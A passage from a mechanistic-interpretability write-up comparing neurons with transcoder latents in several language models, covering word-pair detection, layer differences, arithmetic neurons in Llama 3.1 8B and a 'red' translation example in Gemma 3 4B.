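In Gemma 3 4B, eight neurons together detected a word pair almost as well as the transcoder did, but almost no neuron responded most strongly to the pair it helped detect. We would expect this if each neuron helps detect many phrases. The result doesn't establish superposition, because 1,500 pairs are far fewer than the 10,240 neurons in one layer.

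The last column also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. The table's transcoder for Qwen 3 4B was trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC, but its strongest examples contained the pair only 2.6% of the time. Transcoders can therefore provide a separate latent for most word pairs, but not every transcoder does. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these pairs as separate features.

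Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 90,000 neurons per layer in the experts that the router chooses from. That is roughly nine times as many as in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, which may allow more neurons to specialise. It also leaves less for a transcoder to add. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models.

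### Early and late layers

The word-pair results and the low share of neuron features in early layers both suggest that neurons are shared more heavily in those layers. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found their clearest shared neurons in early layers. A transcoder is therefore most likely to be useful in early layers, particularly for rare and specific features. In later layers, the neurons are worth examining first. But the researchers did not run the word-pair test on later layers, and the number of neuron features in early layers depends on how they train the transcoder.

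Arithmetic is a later-layer computation that neurons describe well. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that write to the same part of the residual stream and found 87, of which 63 were closely aligned with neurons. Removing all 87 latents lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% left after removing the 28 neurons.

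Removing only the 63 aligned latents left an accuracy of 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to become important when the aligned latents are missing.

Neurons can share features in later layers too. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them responds only to red. One also responds to "transparent", another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has a latent that responds only to "red", and its decoder direction is approximately

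0.68 × (red and transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + smaller amounts of two other neurons.

This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the latent's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The latent gives a clearer description than any of the neurons, and the sum shows which neurons the latent combines. This is a single example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model itself treats the combination as a feature.
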